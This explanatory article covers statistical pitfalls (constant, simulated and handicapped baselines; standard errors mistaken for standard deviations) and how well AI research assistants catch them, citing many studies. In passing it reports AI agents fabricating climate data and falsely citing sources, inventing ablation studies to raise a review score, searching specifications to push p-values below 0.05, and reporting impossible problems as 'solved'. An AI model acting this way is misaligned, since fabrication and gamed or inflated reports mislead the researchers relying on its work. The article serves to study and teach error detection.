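# Training AI research assistants to catch degenerate baselines and inflated effect sizes

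## Baselines, effect sizes and what an assistant is asked to do

Quantitative research mostly works by comparison. A researcher measures an outcome under some treatment, method or model and compares it with a baseline, or control, which shows what happens without the treatment. The effect size is the size of the difference. Language-model assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini now do part of this work, from writing the analysis code to drafting the results paragraph, so they may encounter comparisons that a careful statistician would reject. Some baselines cannot vary or were never measured, and a wrong denominator or a small sample can make an effect size several times too large. To judge whether an assistant catches such faults, a reader needs to understand a few statistical ideas and know what the user asked the assistant to do.

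### A small experiment

In an invented example, twenty students sit the same reading test. Ten had the usual lessons, which serve as the baseline, and ten took a new course.

| Group | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual lessons (baseline) | 41, 44, 45, 46, 48, 52, 54, 55, 56, 59 | 50 | 6 | 1.9 |
| New course | 46, 49, 53, 54, 56, 56, 58, 59, 63, 66 | 56 | 6 | 1.9 |

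Each group's mean is the sum of its scores divided by ten, and the new course's mean is 6 points higher. The standard deviation describes how spread out the individual scores are around that mean. For the baseline, the squared differences between each score and the mean of 50 add up to 324. Dividing by one less than the number of scores gives 324 / 9 = 36, and the square root of 36 is 6. The new-course scores are different, but their squared differences from their own mean also add up to 324, so their standard deviation is also 6.

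The standard error measures how far the mean would typically move if someone repeated the experiment with new students. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, here 6 / √10 = 1.9. With more students, the standard deviation stays near 6 because students differ from one another as much as before, but the standard error shrinks to 0.95 with forty students in the group and 0.19 with a thousand. In a medical example from *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025), blood sugar readings from 36 people have a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, so the standard error is 5. In 10,000 imagined repeats of that study, the means had a standard deviation of 5.01.

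People often confuse the standard error with the standard deviation, and *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* ranks this mix-up among the most common data entry errors in such reviews. Pharmacology journals are also full of graphs that show the mean with its standard error, and *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* warns that some readers think those error bars show the variability of the data.

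Cohen's d is the difference between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. To get the pooled standard deviation, we add the two groups' sums of squares, divide by the total number of scores minus two, and take the square root. Here that is √(648 / 18) = 6, so d = (56 − 50) / 6 = 1.0. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student on the new course did better than about 84% of the baseline group. By the usual labels, which *Effects of movement behaviors on preschoolers' cognition* applies to trials with young children, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In small samples d tends to be slightly too high, and *Brain-wide inferiority and equivalence tests in fMRI group analyses* recommends a correction, especially below twenty observations per group. For the reading test the correction lowers d to about 0.96. Because the standard deviation is in the denominator, a baseline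 with no variation, or a standard error used in place of the standard deviation, can inflate d much more without any change in how well the course works.

A p-value does not measure the size of an effect. The difference of 6 points has a standard error of 6 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 2.68, so the t statistic is 6 / 2.68 = 2.24. With twenty students, that gives a two-sided p-value of 0.038. If the course made no difference and every other assumption behind the test held, about 38 in 1,000 such experiments would produce a t statistic at least this far from zero. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the p-value tests all the assumptions at once, including those about how the researchers collected the data and chose what to present. A made-up baseline can therefore produce a tiny p-value.

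The p-value is also not the probability that the course has no effect, and it depends heavily on sample size. If the means and standard deviations stay the same, so that d remains 1.0, p is 0.15 with five students per group and below 0.0001 with forty. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. A common one is that a significant result must be large or meaningful. A confidence interval gives a better idea of which effect sizes are compatible with the data. For the reading test, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 11.6 points, so the data fit a trivial gain about as well as a very large one.

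Statistical power is the probability that a study will yield a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. If the new course truly raised scores by half a standard deviation, an experiment with ten students per group would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the gain at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Greenland and colleagues write that even large effects may be "drowned in noise" when a study is small. The estimates that do reach significance in such a study tend to be exaggerated.

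### Four situations

Suppose nobody tested the ten baseline students, and someone filled the column with the expected average, 50, for all ten. An assistant's chance of catching this depends partly on the request that comes with the data.

A user may ask the assistant to find faults, much as a journal editor asks a referee. The request itself signals that something may be wrong. Most tests of error detection take this form or a similar one. For example, in *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine learning papers, altered about 2% of the text to introduce one methodological flaw, and had models choose the sounder version.

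A user may instead paste in a table of results and ask for an interpretation. The assistant then sees means and p-values, often without the scores behind them, and the user hasn't asked for criticism. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model summaries of four synthetic datasets, including an underpowered comparison with six observations in each family of tasks. When the request was neutral, a model judge (a second language model that scores the answers) found a wrong conclusion in 1 of 120 reports, but some slanted requests raised that rate sharply.

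The assistant may also run the analysis itself, as a coding agent that opens the files and writes and executes the code. It can then inspect every score and spot ten identical values, but it can also introduce the fault itself. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on agents in the Earth sciences, records cases in which a download failed and the agent filled in the missing variables with random numbers. Early versions of the system also produced synthetic climatologies, the long-run averages against which scientists measure unusual weather, and falsely cited real datasets as their source. In those cases the assistant had simulated the baseline.

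Agents also make less obvious errors. *Fail Loudly* (2026) calls plausible but wrong outputs "silent errors" when they come with no sign of failure. Its audit found them even in an agent that repeatedly checked its work. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), some agents' reported p-values bunched just below 0.05, mostly because the agents had searched among alternative specifications, including different measures of employment. This behaviour varied with the model and the context.

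Last, the user may consider the analysis finished and want only a write-up or a chart. The assistant is then under pressure to produce a complete and convincing text. When an automated reviewer criticized a lack of ablation studies (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes), the writing agent in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) often invented some, and its review score went up. For charts, *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (2026) reports that models can identify some problems within a single column but are unreliable when a problem spans several columns or requires outside knowledge. A column of ten 50s is one of the easier problems. If the person who made up the scores had added random variation, detecting the fabrication would require knowing where the numbers came from.

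The most common requests to AI assistants do not appear to be those that invite criticism. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Among those who used coding agents, 97% had AI write code for data analysis, as did 77% of those who used AI without agents. Editing prose came next, ahead of advice on methods. Only 20% used coding agents regularly, and the sample probably over-represents people curious about AI because the invitation offered access to a paid AI account. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), which reports on a Springer Nature survey of 10,480 researchers, shows a similar pattern. Nearly half often use AI for gathering information and editing, and fewer often use it for reviewing papers.

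### Four points at which an assistant can lose a fault

Whatever the request, an assistant must do four things to alert the user to a flaw. It must know the relevant principle (for instance, that a baseline must be free to vary), notice that the case violates it, give the flaw enough weight to change the conclusion, and tell the user. A failure at any step leaves the user with the same bad number, but the remedies differ. For example, more statistics training will do little for a model that can already state the principle.

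A model can know enough to catch a flaw and still miss it unless told to look. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), GPT-4o objected to a flawed premise only 11.0% of the time when nobody told it to check, and DeepSeek-V3 40.5%. The rates were substantially higher across the tested models when they were explicitly instructed to look for errors, so they had the knowledge to catch much of what they missed. Both models are old, and newer ones object unprompted far more often, at least in some fields.

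*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows several of these failures in a test of engineering mechanics. The test has 30 pairs of problems, each with a valid version and one that a single changed value or assumption makes physically impossible. In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push up but not pull down. The loads force the left end to lift by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible version a gauge shows it 2.84 mm lower. Haiku 4.5 accepted the reading and used it in its answer. It could not solve any of the 25 separate valid problems of this difficulty, so it may have lacked the necessary knowledge as well as failing to check the reading. Sonnet 5 examined the reading but concluded that it confirmed contact with the bed. Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge was inconsistent with the model of the beam, set the reading aside, solved the corrected problem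 and marked the original as "solved". GPT-6-Astra reported that the contradiction made the problem unsolvable.

Fable 5.1's reply is a borderline case of failing to tell the user, because the answer states the contradiction but a program that reads only the status field would miss it. When strong models failed, they usually failed this way. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems in the first round of tests. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still reported success.

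A model that gives a flaw too little weight mentions it in the answer but ignores it in the conclusion. Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalT5k*, gave five older models 1,000 cases in which the evidence did not support a causal claim. The models detected the problem in 77% to 91% of cases, but in about half of all cases they detected it and still gave a final answer that did not reflect it. The distinctions from these three tests apply to faulty baselines, but the percentages do not, because none of the tests involved a control group.

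### Hit rate and false alarm rate

An assistant that objected to every analysis would catch every flaw but be useless. Testers therefore need both analyses with a planted flaw and their clean twins, which are the same analyses without the flaw. The hit rate is the share of flawed analyses in which the assistant names the flaw. The false alarm rate is the share of sound analyses in which it reports a serious flaw. The counts below come from a repeat run of Sonnet 5.5 on the mechanics problems of Yang and Wang.

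| | Assistant reports a serious flaw | Assistant reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed version (30) | 27 hits | 3 misses |
| Clean twin (30) | 1 false alarm | 29 correct passes |

The hit rate is 27 / 30 = 90% and the false alarm rate is 1 / 30 = 3%. For gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open-weight model, the rates are 10 / 30 = 33% and 14 / 30 = 47%, so it rejected sound problems more often than flawed ones. Yang and Wang counted any refusal or withheld answer as a rejection, whether or not the model named the flaw. The only reason gpt-oss-120b gave was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so its hit rate falls to zero if a rejection must name the flaw to count. This stricter definition hardly affects the other 13 models, which named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections in the first round.

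A single accuracy figure hides this kind of behaviour. In a balanced set of 100 causal claims, Geng and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims (its hit rate) but also 60% of the valid ones (its false alarm rate). Its overall accuracy was 68%, which is mediocre but doesn't show that the model rejects most claims, valid or not. Users would soon learn to ignore objections from a model that raises them so often.

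The two rates also tend to rise together when a model is urged to look harder. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models that read both images and text could find errors in a chain of reasoning. Omissions were the hardest type of error for all the models, as they were for people. Unlike a contradiction, an omission has no specific passage to point to. When prompts were aimed at omissions, the models caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. An unmeasured baseline is often this kind of omission, with a plausible number given in place of a measurement.

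## Baselines that cannot vary or were never measured

Three kinds of baseline can fail to show what would have happened without the treatment, and an assistant has to look in a different place to catch each one. A zero-variance control has the same value for every observation. A simulated baseline consists of values that someone assumed, calculated or generated with a model rather than observed. A handicapped baseline is a real measurement of a method that did not get a fair chance, for example because nobody tuned it.

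| Kind | Effect on the result | Where the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-variance control | The control group's spread disappears, so effect sizes in units of spread grow or become undefined | In the data, as one repeated value |
| Simulated baseline | Any error in the assumption goes straight into the effect | In the origin of the data: code, source files, the user's account |
| Handicapped baseline | The difference is real, but a fair opponent would have narrowed or reversed it | In the methods: tuning, scoring, computing budget |

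The faults can overlap. The ten invented 50s in the reading test are both constant and simulated, and adding random variation would fix only the first fault. In the taxonomy of Ebadian and colleagues, the handicapped baseline falls under "unfair comparison", where one side gets more tuning, more information, a stronger prompt or a more lenient scoring rule.

### Ten identical controls

Suppose ten control runs of a program all score exactly 0.50, while ten treatment runs have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The control's squared deviations add up to 0 and the treatment's to 9 × 0.05² = 0.0225. The pooled standard deviation is √(0.0225 / 18) = 0.0354, so Cohen's d is 0.10 / 0.0354 = 2.8. Dividing by the treatment's standard deviation instead gives 0.10 / 0.05 = 2.0, so the constant control raises the effect size by 41%.

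Copying the same control value into more rows inflates d further. With n_T treatment values and n_C identical control values, d equals the difference in means divided by the treatment group's standard deviation, multiplied by √((n_T + n_C − 2) / (n_T − 1)). If someone copies 0.50 into 100 control rows instead of ten, d rises from 2.8 to 6.9, although the extra rows add no information.

Glass's delta is an alternative to Cohen's d that divides the difference by the control group's standard deviation alone. Researchers use it when the treatment may change how much scores vary. For the reading test with its real baseline, delta is 6 / 6 = 1.0. Here the control group's standard deviation is zero, so delta is 0.10 / 0, which is undefined, and the calculation at least stops. Some code avoids division by zero by adding a small number to the denominator. If that number is 0.001, delta becomes 100.

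The p-value is also affected, because an ordinary two-sample t-test counts the ten copies as ten observations. It gives t = 6.3 with 18 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.000006. If 0.50 is a fixed reference value, the right test compares the ten treatment scores with that constant. This test also gives t = 6.3, but with 9 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.00014, more than twenty times larger. An assistant that finds such a column should report the raw difference of 0.10, leave out d, and ask where the 0.50 came from.

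Chance almost never produces a column of identical values when the scale is fine-grained. If reading scores are whole numbers with a standard deviation of 6, the probability that ten independent students all get the same score is roughly one in a hundred billion. Identical values usually have a mechanical cause, and that cause determines how serious the fault is.

One cause is a floor effect, where a test is so hard that every control scores zero. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports ten runs of the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The model scored 0.0% every time. A version trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, averaged 0.3% with a standard deviation of 1.1. Those figures are consistent with one right answer in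 300 attempts. That one answer would give a Cohen's d of 0.45, close to the 0.5 conventionally called "medium". In a ceiling effect, every control scores 100%, so the treatment cannot show a benefit.

Deterministic decoding can also keep a baseline from varying. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable word each time, so repeated runs give nearly the same answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues list two models whose developers had used temperature 0 with 64 generations. Those 64 generations would provide little more information than one. The lack of spread would also mislead readers, because the scores vary under other settings. Across random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices), the standard deviation ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points, and changing the computing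 cluster alone moved one model's score by up to 8%.

Clerical errors can also produce a constant baseline. A spreadsheet user may drag one value down a column, or a script may fill missing entries with a mean. A parser, the code that extracts an answer from a model's text, may record 0 when it finds nothing. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a base model that ends its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." and a retrained successor that puts the letter B in a LaTeX box. Both answers are right, but a parser that reads only boxes marks the first one wrong. If a baseline never uses the box, this parser fills its whole column with zeros, even for correct answers.

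### A control of 0 out of 30

Constant controls are much less suspicious when the outcome is yes or no, because thirty identical answers are common if the event is rare. But the data then show no variation from which to estimate how rare the event is, and a careless analyst may treat its rate as exactly zero.

A published comparison illustrates this. In the experiment on slanted requests by Balani and Panda, 29 of 30 reports written under a harshly critical request drew a wrong conclusion, against 0 of 30 under a neutral one. They report p = 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹⁵ from an exact binomial test against the neutral baseline. This test takes a known error rate, r, and calculates how often at least 29 of 30 reports would be wrong:

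30 × r²⁹ × (1 − r) + r³⁰

With r = 0 the answer is zero. With r = 0.0001 it is 30 × 10⁻¹¹⁶ = 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹⁵, which matches the published figure. So the calculation appears to have replaced the observed zero with 0.0001 and treated that as the true rate. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but two other results in the paper support it. For 30 of 30 against 1 of 30, Balani and Panda give 4.9 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which is (1/30)³⁰. For 25 of 30 against 2 of 30, they give 4.1 × 10⁻²⁵, which is the test's result when the control rate is fixed at exactly 2/30.

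Thirty neutral reports cannot establish a rate of 0.0001. If the true rate is r, the probability of seeing no errors in 30 reports is (1 − r)³⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives r = 9.5%, so the data are compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of observations, or 3 / 30 = 10%. (The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is 11.6%.) With r = 10%, the binomial test gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, which is 87 orders of magnitude larger than with r = 0.0001, although both rates fit the data.

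Fisher's exact test avoids the problem by treating both groups as uncertain. It holds the total fixed at 29 wrong reports out of 60 and computes how often a random split into two groups of 30 would be this lopsided. There are C(60, 29) ways to choose which 29 reports are wrong, about 1.14 × 10¹⁷. In 30 of these, all 29 are in the first group, and in another 30, all 29 are in the second. The p-value is therefore 60 / (1.14 × 10¹⁷), or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

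That is 99 orders of magnitude larger than the published value, but the conclusion is the same. The 95% interval for 29 of 30 starts at 83%, far above the control's upper bound of 11.6%. A good assistant would flag the published value, suggest Fisher's test and call the fault minor. It might add that all 30 reports in each group came from one model reading one fixed summary, so even the corrected p-value applies only to repeated runs of that case, not to data analysis in general.

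The same shortcut would be serious in a closer comparison. If 3 of 30 reports had been wrong instead of 29, fixing the control rate at 0.0001 would give p = 4 × 10⁻⁹, while Fisher's test would give p = 0.24. An assistant has to redo the calculation to tell how much the result depends on the shortcut. If it had learned only to recognise a zero in the control group, it would rate the two cases alike.

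### Baselines that nobody measured

The simplest simulated baseline is an assumed chance level. Random guessing scores 25% on average on a multiple-choice test with four options, so researchers can use that figure without measuring it. Because the figure has no sampling error or standard deviation, they can use it to test whether a model beats guessing, but not to calculate Cohen's d. Beating chance also doesn't show that the model beats any real alternative.

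Even a chance baseline depends on how a guesser with no knowledge of experiments is assumed to choose. Ebadian and colleagues show models each pair of experiment designs in both orders and credit a model only if it picks the sound design both times. They put chance at 25%, which is right for a guesser that chooses independently at random each time. A guesser that always picks the design shown first scores 0%, and one that picks a design at random and sticks to it in both orders scores 50%. This matters in practice because many models in that test favoured one position.

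A figure copied from elsewhere was at least measured once, but using it assumes that the conditions were the same. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes models trained to reason in Greek, reports that an earlier draft wrongly credited one of them with a rise from 63.2 to 75.8 on commonsense questions. The 63.2 came from a different base model. The trained model's own base had scored 82.4, so the supposed gain of 12.6 points was a loss of 6.6. Both numbers in the original comparison look plausible, so an assistant could catch the mistake only by tracing the 63.2 to its source.

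Baseline scores copied from elsewhere can also mislead critics. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They compared each paper's scores for the untrained models with official or standardised scores for the same models. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting points, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the official score of the model it started from. This is good reason to doubt the reported gains, but it doesn't show how large the true gains are, because a more favourable evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too. Some official scores were also obtained with worked examples in the prompt, and Chandak and colleagues concede that this makes the comparison not fully fair. Measuring the true gains requires running both models under the same procedure.

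A newer kind of simulated baseline uses language models in place of people. A researcher describes a person to the model (age, education, political views) and records how it answers a survey or behaves in an experiment. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) reviews the evidence. In the largest replication it cites, covering 156 experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects found in people. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Both rates vary by model, but with maxima this close, a significant result from simulated participants is weak evidence that real ones would show the effect.

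The size of the effect is unreliable as well. Two large comparisons found that models overestimate human effects on average, and several studies found that simulated answers vary less than human ones. Lower variation alone inflates Cohen's d. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 12 and simulated answers have one of 6, the same 3-point difference gives d = 0.25 for people and 0.50 for the model.

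The worst arrangement is to compare a real treatment group with a simulated control group. When a model simulates both groups and errs equally in both, the errors cancel in the difference. Hullman and colleagues show that bias arises when the errors are correlated with the variable under study. Simulating only the control group builds in that correlation, because the model's errors affect only that group. If the model rates everyone's wellbeing 2 points too low, the treatment will appear 2 points more beneficial than it is, however many participants the model simulates.

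Simulated participants do have legitimate uses. Hullman and colleagues accept them for exploration, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing which of several designs to run with people. For a conclusion about people, they recommend statistical calibration, which combines a large simulated sample with a smaller human one. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

corrected mean = mean of the large simulated sample + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in the shared sample

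In an invented example, 10,000 simulated answers average 60. The researcher also has both human and simulated answers for 200 further cases, where people average 52 and the model averages 59. The correction is therefore −7, and the corrected mean is 53. If the human-minus-simulated differences have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is about 10 / √200 = 0.71. The 200 human answers alone, with a standard deviation of 12, would give a standard error of 0.85. Adding the 10,000 simulated answers therefore improves precision about as much as surveying nearly 90 more people, which is useful but far from 10,000. The correction also assumes that the 200 cases represent the population.

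### Baselines that were bound to lose

A handicapped baseline is harder to see in the data because its values are real and vary normally. The best count of how often researchers use one comes from fluid simulation, where many papers claim that machine learning solves partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 76 papers that made this claim. They judged that 60 (79%) had compared against a weak baseline, 14 had made a fair comparison, and 2 were doubtful.

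They applied two rules. The first is to compare solvers at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate, so comparing a rough machine-learning answer with a very precise standard one is unfair. Such a comparison could make a solver appear orders of magnitude faster than itself. The second rule is to compare with an efficient method for the equation at hand, since an inefficient one can also exaggerate the speedup by orders of magnitude.

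McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven, the standard method beat the machine-learning solver. One solver reported as 24 times faster than the standard method turned out to be 10 times slower, and another's advantage shrank from about 1,000 times to 7 times. Papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements, so a very large speedup is a reason to inspect the baseline. The 79% figure should not be applied to other fields, because the search covered only fluid-related equations. The search also ended in April 2023, and two specialists made the judgements.

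Unequal tuning has a similar effect in language model training. An optimizer adjusts a model's parameters during training, and AdamW has long been the standard one. Many papers claim that a new optimizer reaches the same result 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) took a widely copied AdamW recipe for a small model and changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. This change made AdamW up to twice as fast. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a carefully tuned AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

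Giving every method the same settings does not guarantee a fair comparison. Wen and colleagues found that the best value of one setting, weight decay, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for another optimizer, Lion. A shared value would handicap at least one of them. An assistant that reads "we used identical settings for a fair comparison" should therefore not assume the comparison was fair. A limit on model size can also handicap a baseline. Suppose a new system first converts 512 input numbers into ten concepts and then predicts a label from those ten. If the researcher restricts the baseline to the 11 parameters of the second step, the baseline cannot assign even one weight to each input.

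An assistant that dismissed every claimed improvement over AdamW would sometimes be wrong, because later tests found gains even against strong baselines. No alternative beat an equally well-tuned AdamW on two of the four tasks in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), but two alternatives clearly beat it on a third, a language task. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), using a setting adopted from Wen and colleagues, reports that a newer optimizer keeps a 20% to 30% speedup over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and that the gap grows with longer training.

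Results are similarly mixed in reinforcement learning for language models. Hochlehnert and colleagues reran many published models under one procedure, with ten seeds on the small tests. OpenRS's developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. In the rerun, one OpenRS model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 and its starting model scored 28.7%, with standard deviations of about 5 and 6 points. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same starting model, improved reliably, as did models trained from plainer base models. One of these rose from 64.3% to 79.4% on a test of 500 mathematics problems.

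Parsing failures account for some of the remaining gains, depending on the test. Lyu scored the same stored outputs twice, once with parsers copied from public code and once with a parser that accepts a stated answer in any common form. For four pairs of base and trained models with about 7 billion parameters, the average gain on general multiple-choice tests was 22.5 points with the public parsers and 4.0 with the other parser. Where the model wrote its answer accounted for 82% of the pooled reported gain, or 77% when independent language models read the replies instead. On free-form mathematics, where both models already put their answers in the box, the parser made almost no difference, which fits with the gains Hochlehnert and colleagues confirmed there.

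Lyu generated these outputs and chose which parser to pair with which test, so the 82% doesn't apply directly to published scores. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain was due to format. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives another reason not to assume that format is to blame. One of its models omitted the required answer line on 83.5% of commonsense questions, and the paper attributes most of the model's low score to this. Extra training then cut the omissions to 25.7%, but accuracy went from 53.7 to 53.3, so format cannot be the main explanation, at least for those questions.

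This evidence all comes from published research, mostly in machine learning. It shows that handicapped baselines are common enough for an assistant to check for them routinely. It doesn't measure how common they are in the analyses people bring to assistants, and none of these studies counted zero-variance controls.

### When a constant or simulated control is sound

A rule that rejected every constant or simulated baseline would raise many false alarms. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, two base models answered 5,156 Greek questions each, and none of their reasoning texts counted as Greek. After training, about 98% did. The base models' score is constant but not degenerate, because each text could have been in Greek and the same scoring program recognised Greek in the trained models' output. The rule of three puts the base models' true rate below 0.06%. A control is degenerate when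 it could not have varied, and identical values may suggest this but cannot prove it.

Simulation can also be the correct method. The same paper compares six models trained only on reasoning examples, averaging 73.6, with nine trained in two phases, averaging 66.7. A permutation test measures how often chance would produce such a gap by reassigning the group labels in every possible way. The reported p-value of 0.0008 corresponds to about four of the 5,005 ways to pick six models out of fifteen. Nobody observed the reshuffled groups, but they form a valid baseline if the labels are interchangeable. That assumption is doubtful here because the training data also changed between versions. When the test reshuffles only models trained on the same version, just 16 arrangements remain and the p-value is 0.125. An assistant should question the assumption behind such a simulation rather than object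 to the use of simulation.

Some baselines are meant to perform worse. In an ablation, a worse result shows that the removed component matters. A team that will use AdamW only with its default settings can also fairly compare a new optimizer with those defaults. The team can use the result to decide whether to switch, but not to claim that the new optimizer is faster than a well-tuned AdamW.

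## Effect sizes inflated by the wrong denominator or too few observations

An effect size can be far too large even when the baseline is sound, either because the analyst divides a real difference by the wrong number or because there are so few observations that only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, report a Cohen's d of 10.98, and their paper contains enough other figures to check it.

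### A Cohen's d of 10.98

Dwivedi and Soni had five language models sort 200 news articles into four categories, with zero to eight worked examples in the prompt. They scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned articles. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.525 with no examples and 0.866 with two. This gain of 0.341 gives an effect size of d = 10.98 only if the pooled standard deviation is 0.031. The paper attributes this small standard deviation to near-zero variance at baseline, where the model supposedly showed "a highly consistent failure pattern".

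This sounds reasonable, especially to a reader who knows what a zero-variance control does to d. But the paper also gives a 95% interval for the baseline score, from 0.461 to 0.589, which leads to a different answer:

1. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.1275 / 3.92 = 0.0325.
2. The standard deviation is therefore 0.0325 × √200 = 0.46.
3. The interval for the score with two examples, 0.819 to 0.910, gives a standard deviation of 0.33 in the same way.
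4. The pooled standard deviation is √((0.46² + 0.33²) / 2) = 0.40.
5. Cohen's d is therefore 0.341 / 0.40 = 0.85.

F1 is not a simple average over articles, so these standard deviations are approximate. Still, 0.46 is about what one would expect, because a model that labels roughly half the articles correctly produces a mixture of ones and zeros with a standard deviation near 0.5, the largest possible on that scale. Even if the baseline had no variance, the pooled standard deviation would be 0.33 / √2 = 0.23 and d would be 1.5, so this could not explain the published figure.

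More likely, the calculation used standard errors instead of standard deviations. The table compares the paper's values with the results of dividing by each.

| Model and number of examples | Change in F1 | Reported d | Change / standard error | Change / standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0 to 2 | +0.341 | 10.98 | 12.1 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 0 to 8 | +0.052 | 2.14 | 2.3 | 0.16 |
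| Gemini Flash Lite, 0 to 2 | +0.036 | 1.70 | 1.8 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 0 to 2 | −0.272 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Scout, 0 to 1 | −0.182 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 0.47 |

This is an inference from the published figures. It fits the first three rows to within 10% and the last two less well, so the actual calculation may have been slightly different. But all five reported values are more than ten times larger than the intervals allow.

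The paper's own significance tests are also inconsistent with a d of 2.14 for GPT-4o-mini. With 200 articles per condition, that d would give t = 2.14 × √(200 / 2) = 21.4 and a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰. Dwivedi and Soni report p = 0.12, which is close to the p-value of about 0.10 that a d of 0.16 would give. They also estimate that detecting a gain of 0.04 with 80% power would take at least 700 articles, which implies a d of about 0.15. If d were 2.14, five articles per condition would be enough.

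Llama 3.1 8B's improvement is real, since a d of 0.85 with 200 articles still gives a p-value far below 0.0001. An assistant reviewing the paper should keep that finding and correct the effect size. The paper's caveat makes the error easier to miss, because it describes a genuine statistical problem and acknowledges that the number is strange. A reviewer who assumes that disclosing a problem resolves it would stop there, and an assistant that had learned to associate a huge d with a constant baseline might give the same wrong explanation.

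### Standard errors in place of standard deviations

Using the standard error as the denominator multiplies d by √n, so the error grows with sample size. The reading test's d of 1.0 becomes 3.2 with ten students per group and would become 14 with 200.

Kadlec, Sainani and Nimphius (2022), in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that a widely cited meta-analysis of strength training had used a standard error in place of a standard deviation. In one included study, athletes increased their average squat from 123 to 148 kg. The meta-analysts divided the 25 kg gain by the standard error of 1.7 kg and, after a small-sample correction, got an effect size of 14.1. Using the standard deviation of 7.7 kg gives 3.1. An improvement of 14 standard deviations would have meant an average gain of about 110 kg in eight weeks.

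Kadlec and colleagues then checked 20 of the most cited meta-analyses in the field and found the same mistake in at least nine. Five others did not report individual effects, so the true number may be higher. The mistake accounted for 13 of the 22 effect sizes above 3. An effect size above 3 is therefore a good reason to check the denominator, though some of the other nine may have been genuine, for instance because the participants were still growing.

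Smaller errors are harder to spot. Sandercock (2024), in *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, rechecked a meta-analysis of whether recreational football improves adults' aerobic fitness. Nine of its 16 effect sizes used standard errors instead of standard deviations, but only three of the nine were unusually large, at around 3. Correcting all nine reduced the pooled effect from 1.46 to 0.54. Football's apparent advantage over running fell from 0.68 to 0.29, and then to a non-significant 0.20 once Sandercock removed two suspected duplicate studies. The original trials clearly labelled their standard errors, so anyone who opened them could have found the mistake. *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis* recommends checking the denominator whenever an effect exceeds 1, which would catch more cases than checking only effects near 3.

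These studies show that people often make this error and that reviewers let it through, even though correcting it only requires multiplying by √n. None of the studies tested language models.

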